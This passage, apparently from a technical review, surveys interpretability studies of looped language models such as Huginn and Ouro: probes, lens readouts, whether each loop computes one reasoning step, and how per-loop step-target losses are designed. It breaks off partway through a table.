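A readout method such as the logit lens can recover information that the next loop is unable to use. Liang and colleagues copied the vector for an early entity to a later position in the chain and checked whether the model applied the next relation to it. With a newly computed vector, the score for the correct next entity was 0.650. With the vector for the same entity after more loops, the score was 0.038. The logit lens still identified the entity in the older vector 96.9 percent of the time, so a supervisor who relied on the lens would have passed both vectors as correct. Adding a direction that separates new vectors from old ones restored the score to 0.698.

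The opposite error is to conclude that a state is empty because one method of reading it shows nothing. Wang and Reid worked mainly with the Jacobian lens, which estimates from 1,000 text passages how changes in an early state affect a later target state, uses this estimate to translate the early state into the target's terms, and then applies the output head. With Ouro's final state as the target, the lens produced only punctuation throughout loops 1 to 3. When they used the state at the end of each loop as the target instead, "Italy" was already readable in loop 2 for a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot.

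## What loops compute when only the answer is graded

Several groups have used these tools to study looped models trained with a loss on the final answer alone. Their findings are the baseline for step targets, because grading every loop would add little if such models already computed one reasoning step per loop. Some models do, but others compute two steps per loop, change the number of steps per loop partway through, or reach the answer without any readable intermediate result. Which of these a model does often depends mainly on the random seed that set its starting weights and training data.

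### Looped and ordinary models on the ring

Sesodia and colleagues compared a four-layer block that runs eight times with an ordinary 32-layer transformer. Each prompt lists the 16 links of a ring in scrambled order and asks which node is a given number of hops, from 1 to 15, after a starting node. Training began with single hops and widened to all 15 distances by step 30,000 of 100,000. For each setting, they trained five models from different seeds and counted a model as successful if it scored at least 80 percent at every distance.

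| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 | Ordinary, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At the highest learning rate, the looped model always learned the task, while the ordinary one never did, even though the ordinary one had eight times as many weights. Most of this gap disappeared at the middle rate, where the looped model's main advantage was learning faster (45,000 steps on average against 55,000). An ordinary transformer can therefore solve the task too, but over a narrower range of learning rates. On a ring of 32 nodes, where walking backward is never shorter, both did poorly. One of the three looped models learned the first six distances, but the other two and all three ordinary models never got beyond a single hop.

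How the layers divide into loops also matters. At the highest rate and an effective depth of 32, blocks of two, four and eight layers succeeded in at least four runs out of five, while a 16-layer block that ran twice never succeeded.

The looped model differs from the ordinary transformer in more than looping. Only the looped model receives a learned signal for the loop number, and only its block starts training as an identity function, which passes the state through unchanged. Three of four looped models still succeeded without the loop signal. Sesodia and colleagues report no similar check for the starting weights, which mattered a great deal in other experiments described below.

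### Roughly one hop per loop

Probes show how the looped models reach the answer. For each of the five models trained at the highest rate, the table lists the first loop after which a probe could decode each node of a four-hop walk.

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 2 | 3 | never | 8 |

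The nodes appear in the right order, but all five models need two loops for the first hop, and only B and C make one hop per loop after that. Model E answered 65 percent of these questions correctly. The same ring could appear in both the training and test data for this table's probes, but when the researchers probed model A again with separate prompts, the nodes appeared in the same loops as before.

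In the ordinary transformer, by contrast, one run that succeeded at the middle learning rate had no decodable nodes on the walk before layer 26, but all four were decodable by layer 30. Sesodia and colleagues also got two of five ordinary models to succeed at the highest rate by applying the next-token loss to layers 8, 16 and 24 as well as the last. Although this is a same-answer loss, the intermediate nodes became decodable one after another, at layers 10, 17, 22 and 24 in one model and at layers 16, 17, 20 and 28 in the other. Intermediate steps can therefore become decodable in sequence, though at uneven intervals, without looping or step targets.

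To find out how the pace depends on the number of loops, the researchers probed eight-hop walks in models with 16, 8 and 4 loops.

| Loops | Layers per loop | Models probed | Pace on an eight-hop walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 3 | About one hop per loop in two models, which finish by loop 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | Two loops for the first hop, then about one hop per loop, with two hops in one later loop |
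| 4 | 8 | 2 | Several hops per loop, with the answer in loop 4 |

In the third 16-loop model, hops 2 to 7 never became decodable, yet the model answered 99 percent of the questions correctly. Sesodia and colleagues conclude that in most runs a looped model makes about one hop per loop when it has enough loops, and several per loop when it doesn't. Their comparison can't fully establish this, because all three designs have an effective depth of 32. Each loop in the four-loop model has four times as many layers as a loop in the 16-loop model, so it would cover more hops even if the number of hops per layer stayed the same.

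The walk goes forward. Four backward steps would also answer a twelve-hop question, but probes on one 16-loop model decoded all twelve forward nodes with a selectivity of at least 0.92. Selectivity for the three nodes on the backward route was at most 0.29.

Reading the states with the model's own output head gives weaker support. In one eight-loop model, the head favoured the node of hop t after loop t, with probability rising from 53 percent at hop 4 to 100 percent at hop 7. But the head's readings followed the walk in only one model at each loop count, and in the others the head produced only the final answer. Swaps between different rings rarely worked in the eight-loop models, and in the 16-loop models they never combined the two walks above chance. So for most of these models, there is good evidence that the nodes become decodable in order, but little evidence that the next loop looks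 up the node the probe decoded.

### Different speeds from the same training

The twelve eight-loop models and five six-loop models in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* learned walks of one to eight steps, again with a loss on only the final answer. The researchers ran each model on 5,120 eight-step test walks on ten-node rings, applied the output head after every loop, and recorded the model's most common position along the walk.

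| Most common position | Eight-loop models | Six-loop models |
|---|---|---|
| Advances one node per loop | 5 | 0 |
| Advances two nodes per loop in loops 2 to 5, then stays | 2 | 3 |
| Mixed or irregular | 5 | 2 |

Models within a column differ only in their seed, so otherwise identical training can produce a model that advances one node per loop or one that advances two. The rate can also vary between loops of one model. One of the mixed six-loop models advanced two nodes in each of loops 2 and 3 and one node in each of loops 4 to 6. Each record gives only a model's most common position, so it can't show whether that model handles some walks faster than others.

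The researchers used that mixed model to test whether the same weights can take steps of either size. They let it answer an eight-step question in six loops, froze its weights and ran a seventh loop. With no other change, the prediction advanced one node in 48.2 percent of cases. They then trained a small linear layer to adjust the state just before the seventh loop, which raised this to 99.6 percent. A second linear layer, trained to make the loop advance two nodes, succeeded in 98.2 percent of cases. These layers adjust each token's vector separately and have no access to the list of links, so the frozen block must perform the lookups, and the state it receives determines how far it advances.

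Part of this control works through attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. In three such models, copying the patterns from the two-node run into the one-node run raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1 to 65.9 percent on average.

The control failed when the researchers used the layers for eight loops in a row, with accuracy falling to about 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten nodes. The control also depended on how many nodes a model had learned to advance per loop. In the three six-loop models that advanced two nodes per loop, using the two-node layer twice in a row reached the right node in 85 to 98 percent of cases, while using the one-node layer twice did so in 18 to 23 percent.

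The researchers compared training with and without step targets in five pairs of eight-loop models. The models in each pair started from identical weights and trained on the same eight-step questions, but one also had a step target of one node per loop. After a ninth loop, all the outcome-only models still gave the answer, while all the step-target models had moved on by one node. The researchers then fitted linear layers to both kinds of model, as before.

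| Added linear layer | Outcome-only loss | Step targets |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the answer | 100% | 100% |
| Advance one node | 66.5% | 100% |
| Advance two nodes | 50.5% | 13.2% |

Step targets made the one-node step completely reliable but the two-node step harder to obtain, at least with this type of layer. The extra targets also increased the total loss, and the researchers did not adjust for that.

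A similar experiment with the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model shows how a fixed pace can limit a model. The task is to repeatedly delete the leftmost adjacent pair of antonyms from a list of 24 words and name the pair deleted at a given step. A model trained with step targets named one deletion per loop. An outcome-only model correctly answered 255 of 256 questions about the first four deletions by loop 3. The researchers then added a linear layer to each frozen model, trained the layer on up to eight deletions and kept the limit of four loops. On deletions 5 to 8, the outcome-only model scored 98.0 percent and the step-target model 7.8 percent. The two models had trained on differently worded questions, so the grading may not account for the whole difference.

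### Deadlines in the training schedule

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of loops without changing the block. Its models receive a list of n group elements, such as rearrangements of four items, and at each position must output the combined effect of the elements so far. For the box-shuffling task, this would mean reporting the arrangement after every move. The loss grades all positions, but only after the last loop. It therefore trains the models on every intermediate result without specifying which loop should compute each one.

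With each loop, a longer stretch at the start of the list becomes correct. The table shows how fast this stretch grew in models with a two-layer block.

| Loops for n elements | Positions per loop needed to finish | Median measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Across 23 models, the measured speed stayed almost exactly proportional to the speed needed. The loss doesn't require this, since a model with n loops could solve two positions per loop and then keep its answers for the remaining half of the loops.

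Zhang and colleagues also trained models whose number of loops grew only with the logarithm of the list's length. Combining elements in pairs, as Saunshi and colleagues' construction does, would process a list of 32 elements in five loops. The models had eight loops for a list of that length but still moved along it steadily, about two positions per loop. They scored 69 percent after eight loops and 97 percent after 16.

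The rule has limits on both simple and difficult tasks. For parity, the speed never fell below about one position per loop, however many loops were available. For a group of 60 elements, the speed levelled off at about 2.5 positions per loop when the schedule required four.

To test whether the boundary reflects the real computation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position after a chosen loop and let the model finish. The change damaged other positions only if they came later and the boundary hadn't yet reached them. The replaced position itself stayed wrong to the end in most models, but in one model trained on the 60-element group, later loops repaired it almost completely.

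*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for why the speed follows the schedule so closely. Its model reads a table of rules and a list of up to 32 symbols, and each symbol, together with the current state, determines the next state. The model runs one loop per symbol, and the loss applies only to the last position after the last loop.

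Training includes lists of every length up to 32. Position 8 can't attend to later symbols, so the model computes the same thing there whether the list ends at that point or continues. When a list has eight symbols, the loss grades position 8 after loop 8. The model must therefore compute the eighth state by loop 8 in longer lists too. With this schedule, grading only the answer amounts to setting step targets spread across examples of different lengths.

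Zhou and colleagues' outcome-only models come very close to step correspondence, since the answer at position k first became correct at loop k. The researchers then paired lists that had the same rules and the same symbols after position 8. After loop 8, they copied the vector at position 8 from one list's run into the other's. In each of ten models, the run that received the vector followed the donor's sequence exactly for the next 24 steps in all 237 pairs that could show a difference. Position 8 has no access to the symbols that determine those later results, so the copied vector could not have held them. Later loops must have computed them from the copied state. This is much stronger evidence than the ring experiments provide that later loops use the intermediate state.

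Even here, the loop may need to keep updating a position's vector after the correct answer appears. Zhou and colleagues trained other models to keep their answers readable by grading one randomly chosen position in each example instead of the last. When they then froze each position's vector as soon as its answer appeared, accuracy at the last position fell from 100 to 4.1 percent. When they waited two more loops before freezing each vector, accuracy returned to 99.8 percent.

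The models of Zhang and colleagues probably had similar deadlines, since shorter lists also received fewer loops. A deadline limits how late a result can be computed, but not how early, so it doesn't explain why training produced the slowest speed that was still fast enough. The ring models had no such deadlines because every question received the same number of loops regardless of its distance. That may be why their pace varied more between seeds.

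### Walks over memorised facts

In the experiments described so far, the model finds the links or rules in its input. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models to store facts in their weights and combine them, as in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". The input names a starting entity and a series of relations, and the loss grades only the final entity.

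They examined intermediate states most closely on two-hop questions. They left 5 percent of the facts out of all two-hop training examples, so the models learned these facts individually but never saw them combined. A four-layer block run twice learned to combine them, but an ordinary eight-layer transformer did not. The logit lens could recover the intermediate entity in both, but in the ordinary transformer it appeared only in late layers, and the layers after that had not stored the fact needed for the second hop. A looped model stores each fact once and can use it in every loop.

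In the looped model, the intermediate entity was readable at the first relation before the answer became readable at the second. Restoring the correct state at the first relation during loop 1 also affected the final answer. These results fit a model that performs the first hop in loop 1 and the second in a later loop. This order emerged late in training. At first, the model memorised the answers to its training questions, and the lens could not reliably detect the intermediate entity.

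To train models on longer walks, Kohli and colleagues added questions with one more hop each time the model reached 95 percent accuracy on the current length. Models trained with six loops learned up to 13 hops, and those with eight loops learned up to 16. When the number of loops varied between two and eight during training, a model reached about 20 hops. These results rule out a limit of one hop per loop, but the researchers didn't read the intermediate entities on the longer walks, so we don't know how many hops any particular loop computes.

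High accuracy was misleading in an earlier version of the task. Models trained on up to 40 hops did well on 80, even with four loops in training, so they seemed to compute many hops per loop. Kohli and colleagues examined a 60-hop question by replacing one state at a time with a state from another question, and found that only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. In that dataset, many different starting points led to the same entity after a few relations, so the end of the question was nearly enough to determine the answer. The researchers removed this shortcut by rebuilding the task with relations that never map two entities to the same one.

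### Whether a model learns the step at all

A model must learn a single step before it can keep a regular pace, and learning that step is often the hard part. Kohli and colleagues' model with a varying number of loops needed more than 1.3 million training updates to master four hops, then reached 19 with relatively few more. Zhang and colleagues trained 22 models from scratch on the 60-element group, with one loop per element. Eight learned the task, and the other 14 never got past the second position.

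Changing the order of training can remove much of this luck. For the 120 rearrangements of five items, the normal curriculum failed every time. When Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on pairs for a long time, so that it learned how any two rearrangements combine, all ten runs succeeded and solved one position per loop. They also took four models that solved one position per loop on the 60-element group and trained them further with fewer loops, and these models learned to solve about two per loop.

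Starting weights matter too. Kohli and colleagues normally started the block as an identity function, as Sesodia and colleagues did. With ordinary random starting weights, five models trained with five loops behaved very differently from one another. Some could use extra loops to solve longer walks, and at least one could not.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make models work through the list in order by revealing one element per loop. This worked for parity but failed on every group task they tried, including the 60-element group that some models had learned with the whole list visible. Adding a loss at every loop on the part of the list revealed so far did not help. Intermediate grades therefore may not always make a step learnable, although converted Qwen models did learn the five-box task from step targets when they could see all the moves at once. Zhang and colleagues did not combine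 the per-loop loss with a fully visible list or with early training on pairs, so the failure may come from hiding the input or from the difficulty of learning the single step.

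## What has been read in recurrent-depth language models

The models in the previous section each learned one kind of puzzle, and researchers knew the correct intermediate result for every step. Recurrent-depth language models such as Huginn and Ouro learn from ordinary text, without step targets, and nobody can say what the right state after loop 3 would be for a typical sentence. Researchers therefore give these models short sums or multiple-choice questions and check whether anything that can be read from the state after each loop looks like a step. All the models are open and have at most 3.5 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to a system like GPT-6 Astra.

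### The search for a chain in Huginn

Lu and colleagues gave Huginn arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, which one would naturally solve by first computing 17. They prompted the model to return only the final answer, so any intermediate result had to stay in the hidden states. Huginn ran 16 loops per token and answered only 19 percent of 2,000 questions correctly. For the main test, Lu and colleagues kept 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 6 and 7 in 2 × 3 + 1.

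After every loop, Lu and colleagues ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary by score and noted the positions of the two digits. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should have risen first and the final answer, 7, some loops later. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. Around the sixth loop, the two changed places in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model could be re-evaluating the answer in light of the intermediate result, but they left this for later work.

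These rankings are weak evidence either way. The comparison token was "the", and any digit should rank above "the" once the model is predicting a number, whether or not it has computed that digit. Some of the 67 correct answers may also have been correct by chance, in which case there would be no chain to find.

The logit lens and the coda lens work at different layers of Huginn's block, possibly because the fourth layer's output goes both to the coda and back to the first layer. Lu and colleagues therefore tracked the digits with the logit lens after the third layer and the coda lens after the fourth, and neither showed the expected order.

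Accuracy also gave little sign of hidden steps. When Huginn answered GSM8K problems without writing out its working, its score rose from 3.1 percent with 4 loops to 4.9 percent with 32, and was no higher with 256. It scores several times higher when it writes out its working. Lu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a chain of hidden steps, but that their tools could have missed a subtler one.

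### Three explanations for the negative result

Sesodia and colleagues, whose small models revealed successive nodes of a walk, offer three possible reasons why Huginn did not. The first is that Lu and colleagues trained no probes on Huginn. In the small models, probes often decoded nodes that the output head missed.

The second reason is that Huginn trained with a random number of loops. Each of the small models trained with one fixed number, and its pace adapted to that number. Geiping and colleagues drew Huginn's loop counts from a distribution that averages about 32 but usually gives fewer loops and occasionally many more, so Huginn had no single number to adapt its pace to.

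Third, Geiping and colleagues saved memory by sending gradients back through only the last eight loops. In a 32-loop run, loop 5 affects the answer, but no gradient indicates how it should have changed to help loop 30. The shared weights still learn from the last eight loops, and in runs of eight loops or fewer, gradients pass through every loop.

Ordinary text also doesn't provide a correct node at every step or practice at every length, as the ring task does. Sesodia and colleagues don't claim that their models would have learned to work in steps without these. Testing the two explanations about training would require training a model like Huginn with a fixed number of loops or with full gradients.

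The explanation about readers is easier to test, and *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) comes close to testing it. Its 30-million-parameter model was trained with Kohli and colleagues' recipe on 2,000 synthetic facts and had seen no ordinary text. The correct answer typically reached the top rank after one loop for one-hop questions and after four loops for ten-hop questions. Its lead over the other candidates jumped within a single loop. The intermediate entities were not readable through the output head at any loop.

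This agrees with what Lu and colleagues found in Huginn, but Lam-Muir didn't train a probe for the intermediate entities either, so the experiment can't show whether another readout method would have found them. It does show that the output head can miss most of the state's movement. After the answer appeared, about 96 percent of that movement, measured by squared distance, was along the state vector's existing direction. This mainly changes the vector's length, which the normalisation before the output head removes.

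### Answers that change between loops

Because Huginn trained with random loop counts, its coda has learned to decode the state after any number of loops. The coda's output after loop 5, for example, is what the model would answer if it stopped there. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, used this to follow Huginn through 30 loops on 260 four-choice questions, averaging over 25 orderings of the answer options.

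When asked what starfish are classified as, Huginn first spread its probability over the options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye count a switch when one option leads for at least three loops in a row and another later does the same and becomes the final answer. Switches occurred in 32 percent of cases. In 72 percent of them, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25 percent. One in three is a fairer baseline, because their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100 percent, but 72 percent is still far above it.

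Only 52 percent of the switches ended on the right answer. Huginn was more accurate on questions where it switched than on those where it didn't, but the questions were different, so this doesn't show that switching helped. Huginn's probabilities took 54 percent more loops to stabilise when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated, which is better evidence that the process responds to the question.

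These findings don't contradict those of Lu and colleagues. "Fish" is a provisional answer that later loops replaced, not a step towards "echinoderm" in the way that 17 is a step towards 34. A supervisor could learn from such a record which wrong answer Huginn nearly gave, but not why the model dropped it.

Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, found that such changes often do not help. They compared Huginn's answers after loops 4 and 32 on 128 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 128 from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science.

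| Answer after loop 4 and loop 32 | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 24 | 23 |
| Right, then wrong | 7 | 27 |
| Wrong, then a different wrong answer | 30 | 51 |
| Right both times | 20 | 4 |
| The same wrong answer both times | 47 | 23 |

On MMLU, the later loops changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. On ARC-Challenge, they did slightly more harm than good, and Huginn ended with 27 correct answers, fewer than the 32 expected from guessing. Most of the change came early, and after loop 16 the answer differed from the final one on only 20 MMLU questions and 29 ARC-Challenge questions.

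The number of changes also depends on the question format and how answers are scored. The results in the table come from listing the options in the prompt and scoring their letters. On 32 questions from each set, Luo and Yu also left out the list and scored the text of each answer. The two methods gave the same final answer on only 10 of the 32 ARC-Challenge questions and 12 of the 32 MMLU questions. About 35 percent of the sampled intermediate answers differed from the final one when letters were scored, compared with about 7 percent when text was scored. Averaging over the order of the options, as Cui and Ye did, can't remove this dependence on format.

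Luo and Yu also explain why an answer can stay the same while its scores keep moving. Suppose options A, B, C and D have scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and 0, and the remaining loops add 1, 1, 2 and 1. The final scores are 3.0, 2.5, 2.2 and 1.0, so A still wins, although its lead over B was only 0.5. The one point that all four options gained makes no difference to their order, and the extra point went to C, which was 1.8 behind. In general, A stays ahead if, for every rival b,

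(change in b's score) − (change in A's score) < A's earlier lead over b

A cautious test based only on the size of the changes would declare A safe much later than necessary. In Huginn and Ouro, accounting for which rival gained, and by how much, brought the first safe loop forward by 22 to 34 percent of the run, in addition to the benefit from ignoring shared changes. But this test needs the scores from the finished run, so a monitor can't use it during the run to determine that the answer is final.

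Luo and Yu tested whether the updates favour the leading option by shuffling each update's four score changes among the options in all 24 possible ways. Huginn's real updates kept the leading option in place less often than the shuffled ones, 78 against 82 percent on MMLU and 70 against 77 percent on ARC-Challenge, so they work somewhat against it. There was no clear difference in Ouro.

### Why repeated loops look like refinement

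The states of most of these models have almost stopped changing by the later loops. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 loops on school mathematics questions and measured how far the state after each layer was from its value in the last loop. This distance shrank quickly in Huginn, Parcae (another model pretrained with loops) and a Llama model converted to loop, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

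A state that a recurrent block returns unchanged is a fixed point of the block. For a block with layers B₁ to B₄, this means

B₄(B₃(B₂(B₁(h)))) = h

The individual layers can still change the state. Let h₁ = B₁(h) be the state after the first layer. The other three layers take h₁ back to h, and B₁ then takes h to h₁ again, so h₁ also returns to itself after one full cycle. The same is true of the state after each of the other layers. Blayney and colleagues call these states cyclic fixed points. The state moves through the same four points in every loop, which may be why Lu and colleagues' readings jumped from layer to layer in a pattern that repeated with each loop.

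Each loop also tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary transformer, in which the early layers typically gather information from many positions, probes for the answer work best in the middle layers, and the last layers form the next-token prediction. Ouro follows a similar sequence in every loop. It has no coda, so each loop ends close to a next-token prediction, and the early layers of the next loop convert the state back out of that form. In the converted Llama, the prelude and coda handle the first and last stages, while the recurrent block repeats the middle ones. Huginn's loops also repeat a pattern, but Blayney and colleagues know of no ordinary model that shares it. They attribute this difference to the normalisation after every layer.

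In a relay, the name in the state has to change with every pass, and attention has to move from Ben's line of the table to Max's and then to Eve's. At a fixed point, the state stays the same from loop to loop and attention goes to the same positions, so further loops can't add steps. The changes before that point look more like repeated attempts at the same answer than steps in a relay. In Huginn, probes trained to pick the answers to science questions improved for about ten loops and then levelled off. Luo and Yu's scores also settled. On MMLU, the average squared change in the options' relative scores over four loops fell from 0.61 early in the run to 0.003 near the end.

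This argument is strong for late loops but weaker for early ones. A relay model that makes its passes one at a time and then holds on to Kai also ends at a fixed point. Repeated stages don't rule out step-by-step reasoning either, because a model that does one lookup per loop would repeat the same kind of processing on a different name each time. Blayney and colleagues didn't look for intermediate results, so there could still be a short chain of steps before the state settles.

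Settling does make it harder to carry a result through many loops. For models that don't normalise the state between layers, one can write the update as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R

where e is the encoded input, A and B are matrices, and R stands for everything the layers add. The spectral radius of A determines how fast the directly copied part of an old state fades. In the converted Llama it is 0.48, so this part roughly halves with every loop, and less than a tenth of a percent is left after ten. The layers can preserve an intermediate result by writing it again through R, whereas input injection supplies the question afresh each time.

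Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of stability by training small Parcae models in which a single number replaced A. When that number was 0.25, predictions stayed equally good beyond the loop counts used in training. When it was 1.0, the state kept growing and predictions got worse. They write that it remains unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

Huginn and similar models start from random noise and are trained to reach the same output from any starting state. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, added noise fifty times the size of the starting state to three such models, with little effect on their answers. In Ouro, where the starting state is the question itself, noise four times the size of that state reduced the output to broken or unrelated text.

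### What Ouro's loops add

Ouro doesn't settle as Huginn does, but most of its output is fixed even earlier. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the top token after every loop while eight models generated answers. In the four Ouro models, Parcae and a converted OLMo model, 76 to 89 percent of the answer tokens were final after loop 1. Later loops mostly increased the lead of the token already on top. In Huginn, 33 percent were final after loop 1, and 90 percent only after 8 to 11 of 16 loops.

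Much of any written answer is easy to predict, so these averages may obscure a few tokens for which the later loops matter a great deal. But harder questions hardly changed the pattern, except for Huginn on arithmetic, where the number of times the top token changed rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the numbers grew from one digit to three. On a set of mathematics problems, the number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels in every model.

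Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's internal reasoning traces match its final output better than a written chain of thought does, and they present this agreement between the loops and the output as an advantage. The agreement is less informative for oversight than it seems, because the same-answer loss trains every loop to predict the same next token. The loops should therefore agree whether or not the model reasons in steps.

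Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, tested whether looping brings Ouro's output closer to the information in its hidden states. They had Ouro judge whether answers were safe or mathematically correct, and trained linear probes on its hidden states to do the same. The probes usually did better than Ouro's own verdicts. The gap narrowed as the number of loops rose from one to eight, partly because Ouro's verdicts improved and partly because the probes could recover less from the states.

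That decline may not apply to Ouro's own reasoning. Ouro was judging mathematics answers from a much larger Qwen model, and loops 5 to 8 went beyond the four used in its training. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict whether Ouro's own answer would be right before the model committed to one. This signal became easier to read with more loops in four versions of Ouro and in Huginn. Probes trained on loop 2 or 3 worked equally well on loop 4. A monitor could use such a signal to flag likely errors, but not to identify what the errors were.

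Chen and colleagues also tested whether Ouro can report on its own loops. They added a vector representing a concept to the state during one loop, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Identification improved only when they added the vector in the last loop, so asking Ouro about its earlier loops cannot replace reading the states from those loops.

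### Intermediate results and their use

A supervisor can use the model's own output layers to read a provisional answer after every loop of Huginn or Ouro. Intermediate results that the model doesn't write out are much harder to find, but they sometimes appear. For example, Wang and Reid read "Italy" in Ouro's second loop.

*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) tests what Ouro's later loops contribute when a question requires finding a person's box in one list and the colour of that box in another, much like two passes of the relay. The study takes questions that Ouro gets wrong after loop 1 but right after loop 3. It copies an attention query, the vector that determines which positions attention draws on, from loop 3 into loop 1 and checks whether loop 1 now gives the right colour. Queries from other questions serve as controls. The study argues that the later loops redirect the search, which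 would mean they do more than strengthen a first guess. This doesn't show that the box's name is readable after any particular loop.

Merin (2026) shows in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* why better probes alone may not settle the matter for arithmetic. Merin made ten copies of each word problem, differing only in the last digit of one number, and subtracted their average state to remove everything they shared. At the end of the prompt, a probe could then identify the digit with 92 to 97 percent accuracy in Ouro-1.4B. An ordinary probe, which sees one problem at a time, reached 15 to 23 percent, where chance is 10 percent. With more than 5,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached 36 percent.

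The digit was copied from the question, so a probe can miss even a value that is certainly there. A successful probe is also ambiguous, because every word that Merin varied left a trace in the same place, including a colour in an irrelevant sentence. A probe that seems to read a computed sum may instead be calculating it from traces of the numbers. Sesodia and colleagues' explanation would suggest training probes on Huginn, but these could therefore produce a false negative or a false positive.

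Merin then looked for an intermediate result that Ouro never writes, the sum or difference of the first two numbers in a longer calculation. To separate this result from copied inputs, Merin compared problems that were identical except for a plus or minus sign. Just before the last digit of the answer, the state changed with the sign, but this signal made up less than 1 percent of the variation left after removing the copies. The test also couldn't distinguish the intermediate result from the answer with the third number added back.

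Replacing this part of the state with the same part from another problem changed the digit Ouro wrote in 4 percent of pairs, compared with 0.3 percent for a random replacement. Merin considers it unresolved whether Ouro uses the value.

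## How a per-iteration loss is built

Researchers who look for intermediate results in Huginn or Ouro have to guess which loop might hold them, whereas a step-target loss assigns each result to a loop in advance. Building such a loss involves several choices, some of which change what the model learns.

### One formula for three losses

For a model that runs T loops, the outcome-only, same-answer and step-target losses all have the form

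L = Σₜ wₜ · CE(p(t), y(t))

Here p(t) is the probability distribution the reader outputs after loop t, y(t) is the target for that loop, and wₜ is the weight on that loop's loss. CE is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability the reader assigns to the target. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

| Loss | Weights | Target y(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 1 for the last loop, 0 for the others | The final answer |
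| Same-answer | Above 0 for every loop | The final answer at every loop |
| Step-target | Above 0 for every loop | The step that the schedule assigns to loop t |

For example, the reader of a relay model that makes one pass per loop might assign 80 percent probability to Max after loop 1, 80 percent to Eve after loop 2 and 90 percent to Kai after loop 3. It also assigns Kai 10 percent after loops 1 and 2. The outcome-only loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. With equal weights of one third, the step-target loss is (0.22 + 0.22 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.18, and the same-answer loss is (2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11) / 3 = 1.57. Training with the same-answer loss would push the model to produce Kai's name in loops 1 and 2, although it already does what the step targets require.

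Equal weights are the simplest choice. *Reshape and Recur* (2026), which loops a different type of sequence network, uses them for its same-answer loss. Putting more weight on early loops can hurt the final answer. Le and colleagues report that in the two-loop model mentioned earlier, increasing the first loop's weight from 0.05 to 0.30 raised that loop's accuracy further, to 48.5 percent, but lowered the final loop's from 52.6 to 52.2 percent.

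Ouro learns its weights during training. After each loop, it estimates a probability qₜ of stopping there, and the loss for one token is

Σₜ qₜ · CE(p(t), y) − β · H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of these probabilities. It is highest when they are all equal, so subtracting it discourages the model from putting all the weight on one loop. With step targets and learned weights, a model could lower its loss by moving weight away from the loops whose steps it gets wrong. Le and colleagues describe a method for converted models that gives every loop a minimum weight, which would limit this problem, while fixed weights would prevent it.

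### Targets, positions and readers

When no program can supply the step targets, researchers can take them from written reasoning, have a larger model propose them, or make them by corrupting the correct answer. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) notes that choosing them is not trivial, since they should contain enough information to guide the model without unnecessary complexity. On the relay, the current holder's name is almost enough, because the table stays available in the prompt. But to stop at Kai, the model also needs the number of passes remaining. If the targets omit this number, the model has to track it in a part of the state that the loss doesn't supervise.

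Researchers must also choose which token position the reader takes its input from. They often use the position where the model will write its answer, so the loss applies to a single vector per loop. The other positions still influence later loops through attention. Repeated squaring would need one supervised position for each row of the table.

Some methods assign reasoning steps to positions instead of loops. In LOTUS, covered in Le and colleagues' survey, the model refines a set of extra positions together, and the loss compares them with the steps of a written solution only after the last loop. A low loss therefore gives no information about what any single loop did.

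Sharing one reader across loops makes the model express every intermediate result in the same form as its answer. This suits the relay, where every result is a name. When steps and answers take different forms, they may need separate readers. The RELAY method (unrelated to the puzzle), for example, uses one reader for reasoning steps and another for final answers. The model can then use different parts of its state for the two readers, and the loss doesn't ensure that the part holding the steps contributes to the answer.

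### Three passes in five loops

If a relay has three passes and the model has five loops, the two spare loops still need targets. A supervisor could keep Kai as the target for both loops, or let the token move on around the ten-person ring, which makes the targets Ana and then Leo.

| Loop | Hold the answer | Continue the relay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Max | Max |
| 2 | Eve | Eve |
| 3 | Kai | Kai |
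| 4 | Kai | Ana |
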